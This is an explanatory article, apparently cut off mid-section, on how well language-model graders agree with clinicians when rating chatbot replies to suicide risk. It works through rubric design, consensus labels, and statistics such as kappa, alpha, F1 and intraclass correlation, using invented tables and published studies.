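# Measuring agreement between language-model graders and clinicians on mental-health responses

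## What is compared when a grader is checked against clinicians

Many people bring their mental-health problems to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 1.2 million people a week. Developers need to know how their models answer these users, but clinicians can read only a tiny part of what the models write.

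The usual workaround is an LLM grader, a language model instructed to score another model's response. The research literature mostly calls it an "LLM judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge". The instructions normally contain a rubric, a written scoring guide whose items are called criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes rubrics as a way to turn implicit judgments of quality into explicit standards that different raters can check one by one. A grader may still score badly with a good rubric. The standard argument for trusting a grader is that its scores agree with those of clinicians.

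### One reply and two verdicts

In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm so tired of all this. Everyone would be better off without me." The chatbot says it is sorry the user is carrying so much, asks "Are you safe right now?" and gives a crisis line number. One criterion in the rubric is "asks directly about suicidal thoughts". A clinician marks it as not met, because someone can answer a question about safety without mentioning suicide. The LLM grader marks it as met, citing the question about safety.

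A validation study collects hundreds of such pairs of verdicts and reduces them to a number. Some of the disagreements it counts will come from the rubric's wording rather than from clinical judgment. The rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) requires "at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts", and under that wording the clinician might well have marked the same reply as met.

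### What the scores are for

The mental-health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Belli and colleagues recommend simulating 100 users with two conversations each, of up to 30 turns. Two graders then rate every conversation on five dimensions, which makes about 2,000 ratings per chatbot. In May 2026 a run cost an estimated $220. A clinician doing the same grading would have to read 200 long conversations, and repeat the work for each new model.

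Health researchers have quickly adopted LLM graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies that used one on a healthcare task, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Eighteen dealt with mental and behavioral health. Developers also use graders in safety tests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has one model play out a worrying scenario with the model under test and a second model grade the transcript for flattery and encouragement of delusions. Staff spot-check the grades.

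The scores can also feed back into the models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies and training pushes it toward the ones that earn a higher reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, let a grader with a rubric supply that reward on medical and scientific tasks, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a newer variant in which several graders score each reply and the spread between them becomes part of the training signal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic. Each criterion carries a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable, and the grader marks each one as met or not met:

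reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided, minus signs dropped) ÷ (sum of all weights, minus signs dropped)

Suppose the rubric for the invented case gives 5 points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, 3 points for a crisis resource and −4 for dismissing the user's feelings, with 4 points earned for avoiding that penalty. The reply scores (0 + 3 + 4) ÷ 12 = 0.58 under the clinician's verdict and (5 + 3 + 4) ÷ 12 = 1.00 under the grader's. A model trained on the grader's verdict would gain nothing more by asking the direct question, so the grader's mistake would make omitting the question a habit of the chatbot instead of only distorting a test score.

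### How a validation study runs

Bentley and colleagues tested the graders in an early version of VERA-MH, and their study shows the usual sequence in more detail than most.

Clinicians wrote ten user profiles to generate the conversations that would be rated. The profiles covered four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and different degrees of openness about it. Three language models each played every profile in conversation with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview), producing 90 conversations. Each conversation ended on a reply from the chatbot, so the chatbot always had a chance to respond to something the user disclosed late.

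Six licensed clinicians then trained on the rubric and went through calibration, in which raters agree on how to interpret the definitions. The rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, keeps the conversation supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. Each dimension receives one of four labels: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The clinicians worked through a form of 30 specific items, and the worst failure they found on a dimension determined its label.

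Three clinicians, one psychologist and two counselors or therapists, rated each conversation independently and without knowing which chatbot had produced it. That made 90 × 5 × 3 = 1,350 ratings. The independence matters because raters who confer tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rubric alone leads people to the same verdict. Bentley and colleagues checked for drift after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback, so the raters had some guidance beyond the rubric.

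A reference label is the clinician-derived rating against which a study scores its grader. It is called a consensus label when it comes from several clinicians, by majority vote or discussion. This study used the majority vote of three clinicians. All three chose the same label in 336 of the 450 cases (90 conversations times five dimensions), and they split two to one in 113. In the one case with three different labels, the study used the psychologist's rating. A quarter of the reference labels therefore don't show that one clinician disagreed, and a grader that gave the same label as that clinician is counted as wrong.

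The way a study builds its reference labels can affect agreement more than the choice of grader does. Li and colleagues cite a grader of medical summaries (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) whose agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. The first standard is easier to meet because almost any verdict matches at least one expert when the experts disagree.

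Bentley and colleagues then gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the item wording and instructions from the clinicians' form. They ran each model five times because a language model can produce different ratings for identical text. They computed Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that accounts for chance, between grader and consensus label and among the clinicians.

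The resulting figure applies only to one grader with one prompt and one rubric. All four of these models now have successors, and developers often revise their graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, warns that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier reports because of changes in policies, graders and datasets.

### Choices that move the result

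**Single reply or whole conversation.** A reply can look fine alone but poor in context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary-looking request may mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and Belli and colleagues add that a harmless response can become harmful when the chatbot gives it repeatedly. Chatbots also score differently on the two formats. On Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear suicide or self-harm risk but in 86% of longer scenarios. The scenarios differ too, so length may not explain the whole gap. Longer conversations are presumably also harder to grade, since one bad sentence in twenty turns can decide the label. High agreement with clinicians on single replies is therefore weak evidence that the same grader would agree with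 them on conversations.

Graders and clinicians can be compared on yes/no criteria or on a rating scale. Early versions of VERA-MH gave the grader the full rubric at once and asked for the final labels. Belli and colleagues replaced this with a chain of up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes/no, ordered from the most severe failure to the least. They report that the change increased agreement among clinicians and between graders and clinicians. Other teams use rating scales. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), raters score seven attributes, such as safety and understanding, from 1 to 5. A scale can separate an adequate reply from an excellent one, which a yes/no item can't, but each rater has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4.

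The grader and the clinicians need to use the same rating format. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a psychiatry study, an automated system rated six qualities from 1 to 5, while psychiatrists rated three qualities from 1 to 3, where 1 meant "disagree" and 3 "agree". Both sets of ratings may be informative about the chatbots, but they cannot be used to check the grader item by item, because a 4 on the five-point scale has no exact equivalent on the three-point scale.

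Graders can be checked on conversations with real or simulated users. Real conversations with people in crisis are private and make up a very small share of all traffic. Belli and colleagues considered having people pretend to be users but decided against it because of ethics and cost. Early simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' way of communicating at a median of 3 out of 5, and their ratings of how openly users disclosed risk matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Hints are harder to rate than plain statements, so if simulated users speak more plainly than real ones, the measured agreement will probably be too high.

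Real conversations have a selection problem. Anthropic uses conversations that users chose to submit through a feedback button, and has a newer model continue them from where an older model had gone wrong. This is a useful stress test, but it doesn't represent ordinary use.

Studies differ in who counts as a clinician, and sometimes the clinicians are not the raters. The clinicians who advised OpenAI included psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Bentley and colleagues' six clinicians included psychologists, counselors and family therapists but no psychiatrists, and all six worked for Spring Health. The paper acknowledges that their shared habits and risk policies may have raised their agreement. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria for *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a study of replies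 to users with symptoms of psychosis, but the study leaves expert raters to future work. It reports that its grader agreed with a human consensus, which is a weaker claim than agreement with clinicians.

### Reliability and validity

All of these comparisons measure reliability, which is how closely independent or repeated ratings of the same thing match. Developers ultimately care about validity, which is how well a rating captures what it is meant to measure. For a safety rating, that is whether the reply helps or harms the person who receives it.

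Agreement between a grader and clinicians on whether a reply meets a criterion doesn't show whether the reply helped the user. For example, ten clinicians and a grader would agree nearly every time on the criterion "gives the number of a crisis line", because they only have to check whether the number is in the reply. But one user may call the number, while another may take it as a brush-off and close the window.

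Agreement with clinicians is still evidence of validity. Clinicians have training and experience with people in distress, and the VERA-MH rubric draws on clinical guidelines and suicide-prevention research. If clinicians' verdicts reflect what helps people, a grader that reproduces those verdicts will too, at least roughly. Belli and colleagues call substituting a grader for a clinician a matter of criterion validity, where "criterion" means an outside standard, not a rubric item.

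Clinicians and the grader work from the same rubric, so an error in the rubric will show up as agreement. Belli and colleagues say that experts have no settled consensus on best practice for chatbots and that their guidance might change dramatically. They also note that clinicians may be most familiar with talk-therapy transcripts, while people write to chatbots much more directly than they speak in therapy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) goes further, arguing from three psychiatrists' ratings that expert feedback may not be a stable standard.

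Suppose, for illustration, that the consensus label is right about what helps the user for 80 replies out of 100, and the grader matches the consensus on 90. If all ten mismatches fall on replies where the consensus was right, the grader is right on 70. If all ten fall where the consensus was wrong, the grader is right on 90, which is better than the clinicians who serve as its standard. Agreement is 90% in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what happened to users after the conversation. Bentley and colleagues had no such outcomes because all their users were simulated.

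## Agreement on categories: percent agreement, kappa, alpha and F1

Many validation studies have clinicians and the grader sort responses into categories, such as safe and unsafe or met and not met. The simplest way to compare their verdicts is percent agreement, the share of responses that both put in the same category. Li and colleagues found 13 healthcare studies that report it for graders and experts, with values from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. A study of counseling responses reported 73%.

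Percent agreement is hard to interpret alone because two raters can agree often even if one of them can't tell good responses from bad ones. If clinicians call 93 of 100 responses safe, a grader that labels all 100 safe agrees with them 93% of the time but misses all seven unsafe responses.

Two invented samples of 100 responses make the problem easier to see.

| Table A | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
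| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician: unsafe | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Clinician: safe | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

| Table B | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician: unsafe | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Clinician: safe | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Percent agreement is 90% in both tables. But the grader labels unsafe 40 of the 45 responses that the clinician does in Table A, and only 2 of 7 in Table B. Nearly all the agreement in Table B comes from the 88 responses that the grader and the clinician both label safe.

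### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for chance in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement (0.90 in both tables). Pe is the proportion expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but used each category as often as they actually did. The top of the fraction is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

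In Table A, each rater calls 45% of responses unsafe and 55% safe. By chance, both would choose "unsafe" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the responses and "safe" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so Pe = 0.505. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.80.

In Table B, each rater calls 7% of the responses unsafe and 93% safe. Pe is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.870, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.870) ÷ (1 − 0.870) = 0.23.

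Kappa falls this far because random labels agree most of the time when one category dominates. The raters in Table B agree on 90 of the 100 responses, but they would agree on 87 by chance. Kappa compares their 10 disagreements with the 13 expected by chance, rather than with all 100 responses.

Kappa is also unstable when so few responses are unsafe. If the grader caught one more unsafe response in each table, kappa would rise from 0.80 to 0.82 in Table A, but from 0.23 to 0.35 in Table B. A study with few unsafe responses should therefore give a confidence interval for kappa, a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data.

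### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both rated every response. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed a statistic that also works for larger panels and for data with missing ratings:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the observed disagreement, which for categories is the share of pairs of ratings on the same response that differ. De is the expected disagreement, the share of pairs that would differ if we drew them at random from all raters' ratings on all responses.

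For Table A, the observed disagreement, Do, is 0.10. Of the 200 pooled ratings, 90 are "unsafe" and 110 are "safe", so the expected disagreement, De, which is the probability that two ratings drawn at random differ, is 2 × (90 ÷ 200) × (110 ÷ 199) = 0.497. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.497 = 0.80. In Table B, Do is also 0.10, but only 14 of the pooled ratings are "unsafe", so De drops to 0.131 and alpha to 0.24.

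A dominant category therefore affects alpha much as it affects kappa. With two raters, the main difference is that kappa uses each rater's own rate of calling responses unsafe, while alpha uses the pooled rate.

### F1

F1 comes from research on classifiers, where one set of labels counts as correct and the other is under test. For the category "unsafe" it combines sensitivity, the share of the clinician's unsafe responses that the grader catches, with precision, the share of the grader's unsafe labels that the clinician shares. The formula is

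F1 = 2 × (both unsafe) ÷ (2 × (both unsafe) + disagreements)

In Table A, F1 is 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 for "unsafe" and, by the same formula, 100 ÷ 110 = 0.91 for "safe". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.90. In Table B, F1 is 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29 for "unsafe" and 176 ÷ 186 = 0.95 for "safe", with an average of 0.62. Macro F1 gives the rare category the same weight as the common one, so the 88 easy responses can't completely hide the failure on the 7 hard ones. They still raise the average, and a reader who sees only 0.62 wouldn't know that F1 for "unsafe" is 0.29.

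OpenAI uses macro F1 in its health benchmark HealthBench, and other teams have since adopted it. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4.1 grader on 292 criteria from 50 medical cases and found a macro F1 of 0.76 between the grader and physicians, compared with 0.89 between the two physicians.

Macro F1 has no correction for chance, so a grader can score well above zero without distinguishing safe responses from unsafe ones. A grader that labels every response in Table B safe scores 0.48. Macro F1 also counts both kinds of error equally. Five missed unsafe responses and five false alarms give the same score as ten missed unsafe responses, provided the number of responses that the grader and the clinicians both call unsafe stays the same.

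### The dispute over the kappa paradox

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two puzzling properties of kappa. The first, which researchers now usually call the kappa paradox, is high agreement with a low kappa, as in Table B. The second is that kappa can be higher when the raters use the categories at different rates. If all ten of the grader's errors in Table B were unsafe responses labeled safe, it would have missed 10 of the 12 unsafe responses. Agreement would still be 90% and alpha would stay at 0.24, but kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.26.

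Statisticians disagree about whether the low kappa in Table B is a defect. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that it is. In his example, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both find it in 118 people, and only one of them finds it in each of the other seven. They agree on 94% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this contrary to intuition. But the raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait, so there is no evidence in the data that they can recognize its absence.

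Gwet's more general argument is harder to dismiss. If two raters are each right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of responses however many are unsafe. Gwet's formula gives them a kappa of 0.81 when half the responses are unsafe, 0.45 when 5% are and 0.14 when 1% are. The raters are equally accurate in all three samples, so a low kappa doesn't show that they are bad at the task.

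The raters' unsafe labels become less reliable as unsafe responses become rarer. When half the responses are unsafe and one rater flags a response, the other flags it too about 90% of the time. When 5% are unsafe, the other does so only half the time, because false alarms on the many safe responses make up a large part of the flags. The fall in kappa reflects this real loss of reliability. Werner Vach defended kappa on this point in his 2005 paper *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*.

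Critics of kappa have proposed replacements that keep the same formula but calculate Pe differently. Randolph's kappa sets Pe to 1 divided by the number of categories, which is 0.5 when the categories are safe and unsafe. Gwet's AC1 uses Pe = 2p(1 − p) for two categories, where p is the share of responses placed in one of them, averaged over the two raters. Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right answer or guesses with even odds. Guessing would push the labels toward an even split, so he treats a very uneven split as evidence that the raters rarely guessed and sets chance agreement low.

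The last column below is for a grader that labels everything safe, scored against the clinician's labels from Table B.

| Statistic | Table A | Table B | Everything "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
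| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

AC1 and Randolph's kappa both rank the useless grader above the one in Table B. Randolph's kappa must do so because, with a fixed number of categories, it is only percent agreement on a different scale. AC1 goes wrong here because Gwet assumes that raters make errors only when they guess, whereas a language model that consistently misses veiled suicidal statements is making a systematic error. AC1 may be a fair choice when researchers have good reason to think errors are random. Kappa or alpha is better for checking whether a grader can find rare unsafe responses.

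*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared three language-model graders on chatbot replies to risky requests, including requests about suicide and self-harm. The human raters were a PhD student in psychology and a student of business informatics, so the results don't measure agreement with clinicians. On whether the chatbot had refused the request, each grader agreed with the business-informatics student on 96% of about 25 replies from a chatbot with minimal instructions. Kappa was 0.65 for GLM 4.7 and Qwen 3.5 but 0.00 for Mistral Large 3. These figures imply that Mistral found a refusal in every reply it scored, while the other two each found a non-refusal that the student had also found. Kappa reflected this difference and percent agreement did not, but a single reply is very little evidence for preferring one grader to another.

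The choice of statistic can also make human agreement look stronger than the data support. Yan and colleagues asked two physicians to check the patient stories and questions in their benchmark. One approved 98% and the other approved all of them. AC1 was 0.98, which the paper calls almost perfect agreement, but Cohen's kappa on those approval rates would be 0. If nearly all the cases were good, as they may have been, the physicians had little chance to show they could spot a bad one, and neither statistic can correct for that.

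In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) used Randolph's kappa to measure agreement between physicians rating answers to patients' questions, arguing that it captures agreement among experts better than alpha does. Kappa for the correctness of whole answers was 0.74, which corresponds to 83% agreement with the three categories they used. The physicians rated most answers as correct, so Cohen's kappa would probably have been considerably lower.

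A simpler way to resolve the dispute is to report agreement separately for positive and negative ratings, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends. For two categories, these figures equal the two F1 scores, so for Table B they would be 29% for "unsafe" and 95% for "safe". Reporting all four counts in the table is better still, because readers can then calculate any of these statistics and see which way the grader errs.

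### Near-misses on a scale

With more than two categories, some disagreements are worse than others. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 exactly like a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version with partial credit. Each disagreement gets a weight that grows with its size, and

weighted κ = 1 − (average weight observed) ÷ (average weight expected by chance)

Suppose a clinician and two graders each sort 90 responses into "best practice", "suboptimal" and "high potential for harm", with 30 in each category. Both graders match the clinician on 66 responses, so ordinary kappa is 0.60 for both, even though Grader X's 24 errors are all one category away from the clinician's choice and Grader Y's 24 all confuse best practice with high potential for harm.

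If each step counts as 1, the average weight expected by chance is 0.89. Grader X's average is 0.27, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Grader Y's is 0.53, which gives 0.40. Many researchers square the distance instead, so that two steps count as 4. Weighted kappa is then 0.80 for Grader X and 0.20 for Grader Y. Grader X's result is 0.60, 0.70 or 0.80 depending only on how disagreements are weighted, so a study that reports weighted kappa needs to give its weights.

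Ordinal alpha applies the same idea to Krippendorff's formula. It treats a disagreement as larger when more of the ratings in the data lie between the two categories chosen.

The PsychoSafe results show how much near-misses can matter. Barmina and colleagues picked Qwen 3.5 as their grader because it agreed best with the two students (overall kappa of 0.61 and 0.57). Those figures combine two yes/no criteria with two criteria rated from 1 to 5, and the results for the two kinds differ greatly. The table covers 50 replies.

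| Criterion | Kappa, grader and each student | Exact agreement | Within one point | Kappa between students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses the request (yes/no) | 0.79 and 0.65 | 98% and 96% | – | 0.85 |
| Points to outside help (yes/no) | 1.00 and 0.89 | 100% and 96% | – | 0.89 |
| Uses a psychological strategy (1–5) | 0.26 and 0.18 | 44% and 36% | 74% and 70% | 0.20 |
| Fits the user's situation (1–5) | 0.19 and 0.26 | 44% and 50% | 82% and 90% | 0.29 |

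*In each pair, the business-informatics student comes first and the psychology student second.*

On the 1–5 criteria, the grader's agreement with the students looks poor by kappa but fairly good by the share of scores within one point. Barmina and colleagues argue, fairly, that ordinary kappa is too harsh here because it penalizes near-misses as much as large errors. The students also agreed with each other about as weakly as the grader agreed with them.

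But agreement within one point is a generous standard. Two raters who chose scores from 1 to 5 at random would meet it 52% of the time. If both used only 3, 4 and 5, they would meet it 78% of the time, which is higher than the grader's 70% and 74% on psychological strategy. Like percent agreement, this measure does not correct for chance. Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha would, while still giving partial credit for near misses, but the paper reports neither.

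The grader's errors were also larger on middling replies than on clearly good or clearly bad ones. For psychological strategy, its score was off by 0.26 points on average when the business-informatics student gave a 1 or a 5, and by 1.26 points when the student gave a 2, 3 or 4.

Some researchers merge categories instead. Bologna and colleagues reduced a five-point scale to three points, treating "agree" and "partially agree" as the same rating, because they found the finer distinctions added variability without adding value. Merging is reasonable if nobody will act on the difference between the merged categories. Merging "suboptimal" with "high potential for harm" in a safety test would be a bad idea, even if it greatly improved agreement.

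### Labels and cut-offs

Papers often translate kappa into words. The most common scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who published it in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets it beside a later version by Douglas Altman:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
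| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| From 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Negative | Poor | no label |

Landis and Koch recommended these boundaries as a useful guide but acknowledged that they were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The boundaries are not based on theory or on data about consequences.

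The usual numerical cut-offs are also conventions. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. In psychological testing, 0.70 is a customary minimum. These cut-offs are sensible for deciding whether a set of labels is good enough for research, but nobody derived them from the harm a wrong safety label might do.

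A fixed cut-off for kappa also permits different error rates in different samples. If the grader and the clinician call equally many responses unsafe, a kappa of 0.80 means the grader misses 11% of the unsafe responses when 45% of the sample is unsafe, as in Table A, and 19% when 7% is unsafe. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on how the grader will be used. A developer who wants a rough comparison of two chatbots can tolerate more missed cases than one who uses the grader as the last check before release.

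The Landis and Koch labels cause more trouble when researchers apply them to statistics other than kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The same diagnoses therefore show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to use the scale for AC1. Yan and colleagues used it this way when they described their physicians' agreement as almost perfect.

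### Kappa in studies of healthcare graders

Li and colleagues give the broadest picture of the values that researchers obtain. Ten of the studies in their review reported Cohen's kappa between a grader and human experts in a form they could compare. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78, which the usual labels class as "substantial" agreement.

This median is a weak guide to how a grader will do on mental-health responses. The highest kappa, 0.88, was for GPT-4o judging the quality of medical images. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4o agreed less with people on mental and behavioral health prompts. Results can also vary widely within one study. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form and 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

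The lowest of the ten values came from a study by Yao and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-V3 rated educational dialogues and personalized discharge summaries. Raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to one dominant rating category, but the two numbers alone don't establish that. They imply a chance agreement of 0.51, almost exactly what two raters would get on a yes/no question with an even split. A chance agreement of 0.51 would point to a concentration of ratings only if the scale had more than two categories. A drop of 20 points from percent agreement to kappa can be ordinary, and in Table B the drop is 67 points.

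Only ten of the review's 134 studies contribute a kappa, and they differ in task, grader, rubric, sample and reference standard, so Li and colleagues don't combine them into one estimate. They give the range as 0.59 to 0.88 in their results but 0.59 to 0.93 in their discussion. The search ended in February 2026, and the most common grader was GPT-4o, which is several generations behind the models in use in December 2026. Newer models may well agree better with experts, but the median of 0.78 can't show whether they do.

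## Agreement on rating scales: correlation, intraclass correlation and the effect of averaging

When raters score responses from 1 to 5, researchers usually treat the scores as numbers rather than categories. A grader can then match clinicians by ranking the responses in the same order or by giving them the same scores. Some statistics measure only the order, so a grader can get a perfect result on them while scoring every response higher than the clinicians do.

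### Correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = covariance of the two sets ÷ (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The covariance is positive when the two raters tend to score the same responses above their own averages. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely one rater's scores spread. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two SDs keeps r between −1 and 1.

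Spearman's rank correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. If a clinician gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 5, the rank correlation is 1 and Pearson's r is 0.98.

A constant difference between the raters' scores changes neither correlation. Suppose the clinician scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the grader scores the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both correlations are 1, although the two raters never give the same score. If a developer sends every reply that scores below 3 to a human reviewer, two replies go to review under the clinician's scores and one under the grader's.

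*A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, calls correlation inadequate because it leaves out systematic error. Of the 29 reviewed studies with continuous scores, 18 relied on correlation.

### Intraclass correlation

The usual alternative is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a grader, the variance of interest is the real difference in quality between responses. There are two main versions:

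consistency ICC = V(responses) ÷ (V(responses) + V(noise))

absolute-agreement ICC = V(responses) ÷ (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(noise))

V stands for variance. V(raters) comes from differences in the raters' average scores, so it reflects how much they differ in leniency, and V(noise) is the remaining disagreement. Papers often write the consistency version as ICC(C,1) and the absolute-agreement version as ICC(A,1).

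In the example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 1.67. The raters' averages, 2.5 and 3.5, have a variance of 0.5. The grader is always exactly one point higher, so there is no noise. The consistency ICC is therefore 1.67 ÷ 1.67 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77.

A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC shows that one rater is more lenient than the other. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both in that case. A developer who only wants to rank chatbots may need only consistency, but one who acts on a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement.

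Consistency ICC isn't purely a measure of order, though researchers sometimes describe it that way. With two raters it equals

2 × covariance ÷ (variance of one rater's scores + variance of the other's)

so it also falls when one rater uses a narrower part of the scale. If a clinician gives 1, 3 and 5 and a grader gives 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1 but the consistency ICC is 0.80.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten versions of the ICC in all and ask researchers to state which one they used. None of the studies in the cancer review that used an ICC stated the version. The verbal labels for ICC values also vary. Under one common scheme, values from 0.75 to 0.90 are "good" and higher ones are "excellent", while some papers call everything above 0.75 "excellent".

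### One rater or the average of several

The "1" in ICC(C,1) means that the figure describes a single rater's scores. Researchers can also report the reliability of an average over several raters, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two:

ICC of the average of k raters = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where the ICC on the right is the single-rater figure. If that is 0.40, the average of three clinicians has an ICC of 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67 and the average of ten has 0.87. The clinicians haven't become any better at rating. A paper that reports 0.87 for a panel of ten is describing people whose individual scores agree rather poorly.

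Averaging the clinicians' scores also raises the grader's correlation. If a grader's scores correlate at 0.50 with those of any single clinician, and the clinicians' scores correlate at 0.40 with each other, the grader's correlation with the average of three clinicians is 0.65. It is higher because the average contains less of each clinician's individual error. Two studies can therefore report different figures for equally good graders just because one used a larger panel.

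### Restriction of range

An ICC is a share of the total variance, so it depends on how much the responses differ as well as on how much the raters differ. In each of the two invented samples below, a clinician and a grader score ten responses. They agree on eight and differ by one point on the other two, with each scoring higher once.

| Sample | Clinician's scores | Exact agreement | Consistency ICC |
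| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide range | two each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.95 |
| Narrow range | nine 5s and one 4 | 80% | −0.11 |

In the narrow sample, the clinician and the grader each give a single 4, but to different responses. Their disagreements are no larger than in the wide sample, but there is almost no real variation between responses to compare them with. This is called restriction of range, and it is the rating-scale counterpart of the fall in kappa when one category dominates.

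A narrow range also magnifies the effect of leniency on absolute agreement. In the earlier example, a grader that was one point too generous had an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77. If the clinician's scores had been 3, 3, 4 and 4 instead, the same grader's ICC would have been 0.40.

A low ICC can thus mean that the raters disagree a lot or that the responses hardly differ. To tell which, a reader needs the spread of the scores and the size of the disagreements in points.

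### High correlation with lenient scores: the SIRI-2 study

An early test of language models as graders of suicide-related responses had a wide range of scores. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) used the revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a training tool for mental-health workers. It has 24 remarks from hypothetical patients, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. The rater scores all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The reference score for each reply is the average from a panel of expert suicidologists, which the inventory's developers had collected earlier.

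McBain and colleagues gave the items to three models in June and July 2024, with the inventory's original instructions and no further prompting. Three members of the team each repeated the whole exercise.

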